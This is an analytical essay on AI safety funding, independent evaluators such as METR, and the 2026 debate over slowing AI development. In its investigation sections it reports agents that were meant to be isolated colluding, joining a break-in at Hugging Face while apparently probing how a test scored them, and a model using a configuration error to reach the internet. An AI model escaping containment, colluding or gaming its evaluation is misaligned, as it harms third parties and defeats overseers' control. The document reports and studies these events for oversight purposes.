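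By the same benchmark, $160M would pay for 800 researcher-years at $200,000 each, which in the model would lower a 10% risk by about 0.1 percentage points. To match that, Resolution would need roughly a 1-in-10 chance of removing a tenth of the risk. But it won't fund anywhere near 800 researcher-years. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch. Even if it had 80 from the first day, they would put in only 160 researcher-years by then, at $1M each if they had used the whole grant.

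Each of those years therefore has to produce as much as five ordinary ones. The founders are betting that automation will make up the difference, and planned from the start to spend heavily on AI models that do part of the research. If that fails, the $160M will have funded a good theory group at a very high price. The founders also want results soon, because they think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. So far, theoretical non-profits have failed to change how developers train their largest models.

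Most of the founders were already doing alignment research, so not all of their output is due to the grant. The grant adds computing power, higher pay, support staff and the chance to work in one place, plus any new people Resolution brings in. The work the founders stop doing has to be subtracted from these gains. No one has said that the second round of the Alignment Project did not go ahead because its organisers left, but a grant that moves experienced people from one useful job to another takes them away from useful work, even when nobody records the loss.

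### What remains for a small donor

A donor with $50,000 now gives alongside a funder with $1B. Let *p* be the probability that the large funder would have paid for a project anyway, *v* the good done per dollar by the project, and *m* the good done per dollar by the grant that the large funder makes with the money it keeps. The small donor's money then achieves

(1 − *p*)*v* + *pm*

per dollar. Say that *m* is 1. An excellent project with *v* = 3 that the large funder is 90% likely to support is worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 to the small donor. A weaker project with *v* = 2 that the large funder will never support is worth 2. The small donor does more good with the weaker project.

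Growth in the large funder's budget strengthens this effect, because it raises *p* for ordinary projects and lowers *m* as the funder works down its list. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money.

Politics is the clearest gap. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Scott Alexander wrote that billionaires fund most of the obvious projects, but that partisan organisations and especially candidates need small donors because they can't take certain kinds of institutional money. Leicht is more wary in *The Flood*. He counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington, mostly with similar tactics, and warns that visibly putting a lot of money through so few would provoke opponents.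 He argues that an additional dollar is worth much more if it helps start a different kind of group than if it goes to a well-known one, where it could do harm.

Large funders also avoid people and projects that are awkward for an institution to fund. The outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund blamed its closure partly on friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. SFF withdrew one recommended grant in October 2026 because of the recipient's public statements, and the company that runs its rounds admitted that it had not put forward some applications evaluators wanted to fund. These decisions may all have been sensible, but they leave projects for which *p* is close to zero, and a small donor who disagrees with a decision can fund the project.

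Speed is also less of an advantage for individual donors than it used to be. BlueDot takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000, and by November it had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000. Coefficient takes up to three months on some open calls, and the Alignment Project announced its awards five months after applications closed. A donor who knows an applicant personally can still be faster than any of these funders, but only by deciding within days.

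Some evidence suggests unmet demand for small grants. Grantmaking.ai, an initiative under Manifund, gave $1M to 33 of 581 applicants in a round that closed in July. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding them at the round's average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8M, a very small sum for the field's largest funders. Some may have found money elsewhere since.

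A grant can also bring in other funders' money instead of displacing it. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor and one of the first backers of Lightcone Commons, offered $10M on condition that others put in the same amount. Anyone who helped meet that condition also released some of his money.

### What limits the field's growth

Judging by funding per person, money no longer seems to be the main limit, at least for established research organisations. McAleese's lists imply about 1,000 full-time staff outside the frontier developers in 2025, or roughly $570,000 of the funding in the bulletin for each. If staff numbers grew by a quarter in 2026, funding per person would be almost $1.5M. Multi-year grants, computing power, money for other risks and people missing from the lists explain some of this amount, but salaries seem unlikely to absorb the rest.

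In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recalled that he had struggled to find worthy applications when he first advised SFF in 2021. By 2025, before the funding growth, there were so many good ones, and many were growing so fast, that SFF couldn't support them all. He also had too little time to investigate them properly, which is a shortage of grantmakers rather than money.

Coefficient's technical safety team also had too few staff to review proposals. It gave about $40M in 2024 and over $140M in 2025, as its staff roughly tripled, and one of its grantmakers judged that the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, good projects had been waiting for someone to read their proposals. This supports the view that the field can absorb more funding, but the judgement comes from the team that chose the grants, and it is too early to know what most of those grants achieved.

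By 2026, funders were looking for people to start AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to build them around problems that "no one owns", and offers from $200,000 to develop an idea to more than $200M for expansion. A funder that already had many strong applicants would have little reason to do this. The first 50 participants in BlueDot's five-day incubator went on to raise over $10M in outside funding, about $200,000 each, so people willing to start something seem to find money quickly.

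Experienced researchers may be scarcer still. Resolution admits that funders already struggle to spend their money because there are too few of these researchers, and that its own hiring may worsen the shortage. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Training programmes can expand the supply of beginners quickly, and BlueDot now offers up to $200,000 to people who switch careers. But a beginner who can't find a supervisor may spend a year on a question that an experienced researcher would have dropped in a week.

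One way around this is to recruit senior people from other fields, who already know how to run research but not which alignment problems are worth solving. The Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding an institute, with $10M from Coefficient, that hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 for the following September. The Alignment Project took a similar approach with economists and physicists.

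Computing power is also a constraint, and money only partly removes it. Coefficient tied $52M of Resolution's grant partly to its computing needs. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits, which is more than enough for a small experiment but would cover only a tiny part of a large one. Some of the most capable models are not for sale, however, and Resolution expects that outsiders may need expensive security before developers let them use such models.

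These shortages limit some grants more than others. Giving another $1M to an organisation that can't find a research lead may achieve nothing for a year. The same $1M could pay for five people whom a good supervisor has already agreed to take on and who still need funding.

### Money from the companies under study

More of the field's money now comes from the success of the companies it studies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40B a year to American philanthropy. Stan notes that this projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic had done by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Most of the money would go to other causes, but a twentieth of it would exceed the bulletin's entire total for 2026.

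Critics fear that donors who made their fortunes from Anthropic will favour technical research that fits the company's plans over campaigns to restrict or stop AI development. If these donors fund interpretability generously and give protest groups nothing, people looking for work will go into interpretability, even if no donor interferes with anyone's findings.

OpenAI says that its grant to the Alignment Project did not influence how UK AISI selects projects, and the dates support this. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, applications closed on 10 September 2025, five months before OpenAI publicly joined, so applicants had little chance to tailor their proposals to OpenAI. OpenAI also supplied only about a fifth of the money. However, Anthropic was a backer from the start, and a company that lets others choose the projects still chooses which fund to support. The Alignment Project pays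 for research into misaligned AI, not for lobbying to slow the companies down.

Other arrangements put less distance between AI developers and the research they support. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a pool of just over $10M for independent research. The outside institute that first ran the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, has managed the fund directly since then. Thinking Machines, itself a developer, suggests topics for research using its credits and limits the credits to work on models with public weights.

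Some philanthropists have tried to separate their grants from their investments. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund Coefficient, moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500M into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest, as Tuna explained in Forbes India's *Change agents*. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it would by default donate any equity from its investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Redwood Research gets its money from Coefficient, and OpenAI still brought it in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

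The field is still vulnerable to a fall in AI share prices. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, as are the AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation. He asked how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent got an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Another thought such a fall might not matter much, because AI safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled. That may be right, but an organisation that had hired fifty people expecting further grants would still have to let most of them go.

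## METR and whether outside research changes what developers do

Outside research helps only if four things happen: a researcher finds something out, developers or governments adopt the finding, one of them decides differently because of it, and the new decision makes a catastrophe less likely. The chance of all four is the product of the chances of each step, so one unlikely step limits the value of the research.

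METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has left a better public record of these steps than most groups. It tests what frontier models can do and, more recently, examines the companies that build them. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though it does accept free use of their models. Few outside groups have its reputation or access, so a typical group probably has less effect.

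### The time-horizon measure

METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from task length. The curve can take the form

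p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t = h. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for two hours, because METR's contractors start each task without prior context, like a new hire, and the tasks have clear goals that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier work.

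The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. In January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's progress report of February 2026 already described the larger set as nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's analysis of March 2026 suggested that correcting for noise in the task lengths might also lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. One of the measure's main authors wrote in a METR note of January 2026 that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

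Other organisations have nonetheless adopted METR's time horizon measure. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic gives a doubling time of roughly four months and infers that, if the trend holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

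A government institute, a forecasting group and a developer all use METR's time-horizon measure to describe progress. That is good evidence of adoption, but it doesn't show that any developer delayed a model or added a safeguard because of a model's time horizon.

Developers would probably have measured their own models on long tasks without METR, because customers pay for agents that can finish them. They have less reason to pay skilled people to work through tasks so that anyone can compare models from different developers, and rivals would have less reason to trust a developer's results than METR's. METR therefore made more difference by providing a shared measure than by discovering that models are getting better at long tasks.

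### Investigating an accident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI let two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spend six days on its premises to study the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

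OpenAI was already running its own investigation, with more data and more time, so many of the facts would probably have come out anyway. The outside researchers added an account the company had not written. OpenAI also drew on their work for its own report, so this case too offers evidence that developers use outside research.

The visit led to one small, traceable decision. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators questioned how it had put together the data and pointed out what was missing, it invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts. This decision improved the evidence about the accident but did not concern how to train or deploy a model.

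OpenAI had ruled its planned fixes out of scope, so the investigators couldn't judge whether the fixes would prevent another accident. METR wants future investigations to cover this. According to The Decoder, METR proposes tracing misbehaviour back to particular training runs and asking whether the developer's countermeasures would remove the cause, work that could take weeks or months.

Wijk and colleagues also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even when nobody pays it.

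### What became of the September commitments

In an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. Both companies have since acted on their promises, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks but can require narrow redactions,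 which METR may challenge in public.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs permission to publish. Accenture has a separate commercial partnership with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will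 spend six weeks from early December assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

Outside researchers had asked for something like this well before September. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests of a finished model miss so much because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, and because much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. The September promises came 20 months after METR's argument but only two months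 after the break-in at Hugging Face, which suggests that the companies responded more to the accident than to the argument.

The argument had made some headway, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, months before the accident, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Political pressure also contributed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked its programme to the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Most plausibly, evaluators had a workable proposal ready when the companies suddenly needed one. If so, they deserve a good deal of credit for the content of the companies' commitments, but less for the timing.

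### Has a finding changed a decision?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, come closest to showing that outside research changes what developers do. In May 2026, METR published an original and an updated review of one section and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report as the updated review anticipated (METR, 2026). METR's criticism may have prompted the changes, but the sequence alone doesn't prove it. A more accurate report also doesn't necessarily make the model safer.

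METR later disagreed with Anthropic on a question with more at stake. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider's counterfactual share should be high for this kind of finding, because a company has little incentive to announce that it may have failed to notice its models crossing its own threshold.

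The review was published with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was responsible for much of the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), promised a report on how well Anthropic is meeting its own safety policy, along with new safety and security measures.

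If Anthropic introduced new measures and attributed them to METR's findings, that would be the clearest example yet of research changing a developer's decision. But Anthropic might have introduced them anyway if McCandlish already believed most of what METR reported.

There is no direct evidence for the last step, from a changed decision to a lower risk, because nobody can observe the risk. But we can calculate how large METR's effect would need to be to match the doubling model. Using McAleese's count in that model, each researcher-year lowers the risk by 1.3 in a million, so a year's work by METR's 31 staff should take about 0.004 percentage points off a 10% risk. METR would match that if it had a 1-in-25 chance each year of causing a decision that removes 1% of the remaining risk. That doesn't seem outlandish for a group with staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, though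 it would be for most groups of that size.

### Why developers might leave the work undone

Safety research often benefits competitors who did not pay for it. Suppose a method for detecting dangerous behaviour costs $10M to develop and is worth $4M to each of five developers. The method is worth $20M to them together, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $6M, so each would rather wait for a rival to do it. The public also benefits from fewer accidents, which doesn't appear in any developer's accounts. Economists call goods like this public goods and expect markets to produce too little of them.

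A developer could keep the method secret and use it as a selling point, but then the other four would remain as dangerous as before. A donor-funded group doesn't have this incentive for secrecy. METR puts its time-horizon code and data online, and benefits when more people use them.

The argument doesn't apply to all safety research. If the method were worth $12M to the largest developer, that company would pay for it and the others would benefit for free. Developers can also share the cost, as some do through the Frontier Model Forum's fund, though the fund's $10M is small for companies of their size. The case for outside work is strongest for results that are expensive to get, easy to copy and not worth much to any single company. An independent assessment of a developer is a separate case, because the developer can't produce one itself.

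Competition also restricts what outsiders can publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

### What outsiders can see and publish

Outside researchers' access varies a great deal between projects. For example, METR (2026) had only a short time with Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release, while *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single document.

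| Project | What the outsiders could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, through an online interface, for ten business days | Anthropic could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Hugging Face investigation | The agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information |
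| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | About 11 weeks of internal data, plus staff interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and transcripts | OpenAI decides on access, can request redactions and bars results about internal-only models |

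Giving researchers more access doesn't necessarily let the public check more. Jurkovic and colleagues had the least access and published everything they wrote, while the assessment of research speed drew on far more evidence, but most of that evidence was redacted. Similarly, under its terms, Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will learn only about released models. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

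Outsiders also have much less computing power. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. No outside group can repeat a frontier training run with one change to see whether the misbehaviour goes away. METR doesn't have the capacity to measure every important public model, and its time-horizon page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those it hasn't covered.

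Review within the safety community is often weak. Many groups publish on their own websites, where the only reviewers may be colleagues and commenters. That can work when the material is public. A reader's comment got the duplicate row removed from McAleese's headcount, and anyone can rerun METR's time-horizon analysis, in which METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. But commenters can't find errors in evidence they aren't allowed to see, which now includes much of the evidence behind METR's most important conclusions about Anthropic.

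### Advice that OpenAI did not fully take

On 14 October METR proposed conditions for outside assessments, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of limits on access. OpenAI announced its programme a month later. It accepted the disclosure condition, and Apollo is allowed to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected Apollo's conclusions.

If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors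 can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, but an employee who thinks a safety test is misleading is unlikely to tell an outsider while the company listens. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and is one of three safety employees it later fired. He argued that embedded auditing only works if auditors get the same access as an employee and are not simply hired for a specific job.

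METR signed an agreement with OpenAI despite the restrictions. Refusing would have been a protest, but METR would have learned nothing about OpenAI's largest training run. Transluce plans to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make it easier to tell how much the restrictions matter in practice.

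## Technical and societal alignment in the 2026 debate over slowing down

Technical alignment concerns how AI models behave, while societal alignment concerns the world that uses them. An evaluator with full access to OpenAI could find out whether its models do what the company intends, but that would not settle whether competition between AI companies, or the power that obedient models give their owners, makes everyone else better or worse off. In 2026 societal alignment became an open political fight because the companies began asking governments to slow them all down.

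### How obedient systems can produce a bad result

Even if every bank has a trading system that does exactly what the bank wants, the systems together can still bring down the market, because they react to one another faster than anyone can step in. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing firms' use of trading algorithms.

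Obedient systems can also concentrate power. Soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, but a ruler who can use obedient machines instead doesn't have to worry about that, and better technical alignment makes the machines more obedient. Weak institutions make all of this worse, since even an obvious harm will continue if nobody has the authority to stop it.

Critch and Krueger classify such situations by the number of people and AI systems involved. In single/single delegation, one person or one well-organised institution hands a task to one system. In multi/multi delegation, many people with different aims hand tasks to many systems. By 2020 most research on catastrophic AI risk dealt with the single/single case. They thought this focus could mislead because the single/single case doesn't last. Outsiders will want a share in controlling any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about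 how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups have strong reasons to build their own. If this "multiplicity thesis" is right, solving the technical problem for one user soon creates the harder problem of many users and many systems.

Ordinary law and diplomacy might be able to handle that. Critch and Krueger's hopeful example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Their grim example is the First World War, when generals hadn't worked out how to fight with the weapons they had. They declined to predict which example AI would resemble, and argued for working on multi/multi problems before the world needs the answers. The ozone treaty came 14 years after the discovery that prompted it, which is slow for a technology whose measured abilities double every few months.

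*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to seize it. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over those roles, that need disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. These effects also reinforce each other, because whoever gains economic power can use it to change laws and opinions. A permanent loss of control would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone were still alive.

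One reply is that people with obedient AI systems could ask them to help prevent this, and the systems might warn their users and help them organise. But each company gains by replacing its staff, whatever happens to society, and an obedient system will help with that too. The disagreement is about whether good advice can overcome a collective-action problem, and human history suggests that it often can't, though it sometimes does.

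LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, takes a different route, through the economics of principals and agents. A principal is someone who delegates a task, such as a shareholder, and an agent is whoever carries it out, such as a manager. LaCroix locates misalignment on three axes:

- objectives: whether the system's formal goal matches what the principal really wants
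- information: whether the principal can see and check what the system does
- principals: whose interests count when the people involved disagree

Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others. A system with a perfect objective can still go wrong if nobody can monitor its output, and a transparent system that meets its owner's goals can still hurt the people it makes decisions about. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where a model learns from biased arrest records and the communities it affects most have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering. The argument is conceptual and mostly concerns present-day systems, so it is of little help in estimating the probability of catastrophe. But it does explain why some of the risk could remain even if technical work fully succeeded.

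### Whether the idea is too broad to use

A researcher could fairly object that "societal alignment" covers everything from arms control to wages, and that no experiment would show whether anyone had achieved it. Technical researchers can at least test a method on a model. If the field includes every social problem that AI touches, its importance is enormous, nobody knows how many people work on it, and the estimates in the earlier sections become meaningless.

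The term "societal alignment" is useful for sorting problems, but projects are better chosen at a smaller scale. ARCHES lists 29 research directions, and those for several stakeholders include "shareable execution control", or how several parties could jointly control whether a system runs. Another example comes from *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, an agreement between AI companies to slow down can look like competitors conspiring to restrict output, and existing exemptions protect it only in part. Drafting an exemption that allows safety agreements but still forbids price-fixing would be societal alignment research with a definite product and a known customer.

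This reply works for choosing projects but not for estimating the value of the whole field. A single probability of "societal success" combines a treaty, an antitrust exemption and the survival of democracy, and a project that helps one may do nothing for the others. A useful estimate has to specify whose decision the research would change.

### The companies ask for limits

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards it needs before it builds or releases more capable models. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

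In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate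 of progress, with government help where antitrust law stood in the way. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei asked for slower progress, not a halt. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind backed him the same day, although Elon Musk had a weaker slowdown in mind. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers but do nothing about accidents inside a company, such as the one that prompted the essay.

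Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies for making an illegal agreement. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object only to rivals slowing down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. So the law may forbid the joint slowdown that the companies say would work, although it clearly allows each company to slow down alone, which they say they can't do.

Critics on both left and right distrusted the motive for slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it, and asked why the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicted that heavy rules would stifle new companies and entrench the established ones. This is an objection about societal alignment, since a rule that lowers the risk of an accident by leaving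 three companies in charge of AI creates a new danger in place of the old one. The objection is stronger against rules with high fixed costs than against rules that affect only the largest training runs.

On 30 November the companies renewed their calls for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower frontier development. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, adds that he suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy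 Burnham, for a global pact. No new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb costs that makers of small custom models can't.

### Can a company stop alone?

The case for coordinated slowing assumes that no company can stop by itself. Taken literally, that is false, because OpenAI stopped twice.

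After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned run, which was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training again, more broadly than before. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

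OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The security work also uncovered previously unknown flaws. In September, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

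These pauses were too short to test the claim that matters, which is that no company can afford to stop for long enough to make AI much safer. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, as several estimates suggest, the cost of standing still for different periods is as follows:

| Complete stop by one company | Growth in a rival's time horizon meanwhile |
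|---|---|
| 25 days (both of OpenAI's pauses together) | 15% |
| 6 weeks | 27% |
| 1 year | 8 times |
| 2 years | 64 times |

A customer might not notice a 15% difference, but an eightfold difference would probably lose a company most of its business. OpenAI's real loss was smaller than the table suggests, because neither pause was complete.

OpenAI also had a self-interested reason to pause. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and a company in that position would want to fix its security even if it didn't care about the public. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company will sacrifice its own interests for everyone's safety.

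Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has postponed pre-training of its next flagship model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and over 100 more employees are following, though smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market and was, in Karpf's judgement, ahead of its rivals, and its February policy would lead one to expect a delay in those circumstances. There is no known case yet of a company in second place stopping for six weeks without an incident to cause it.

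A pause by one company also does not stop the others. During the August pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency to advance" and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### A game with two developers

A small game makes the companies' problem easier to see. Developers A and B share a market worth 100. Each can be careful or race. Being careful costs 10 in safeguards, and a developer that is careful while the other races also loses 30 in sales to the faster rival. Each developer that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each developer 100. All the numbers are invented. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

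| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 40, 40 | 0, 70 |
| A races | 70, 0 | 30, 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 70 by racing and 40 by being careful. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 30 when they could have had 40 by being careful. The public also faces a 20% chance of catastrophe, but each company counts only its own loss from it.

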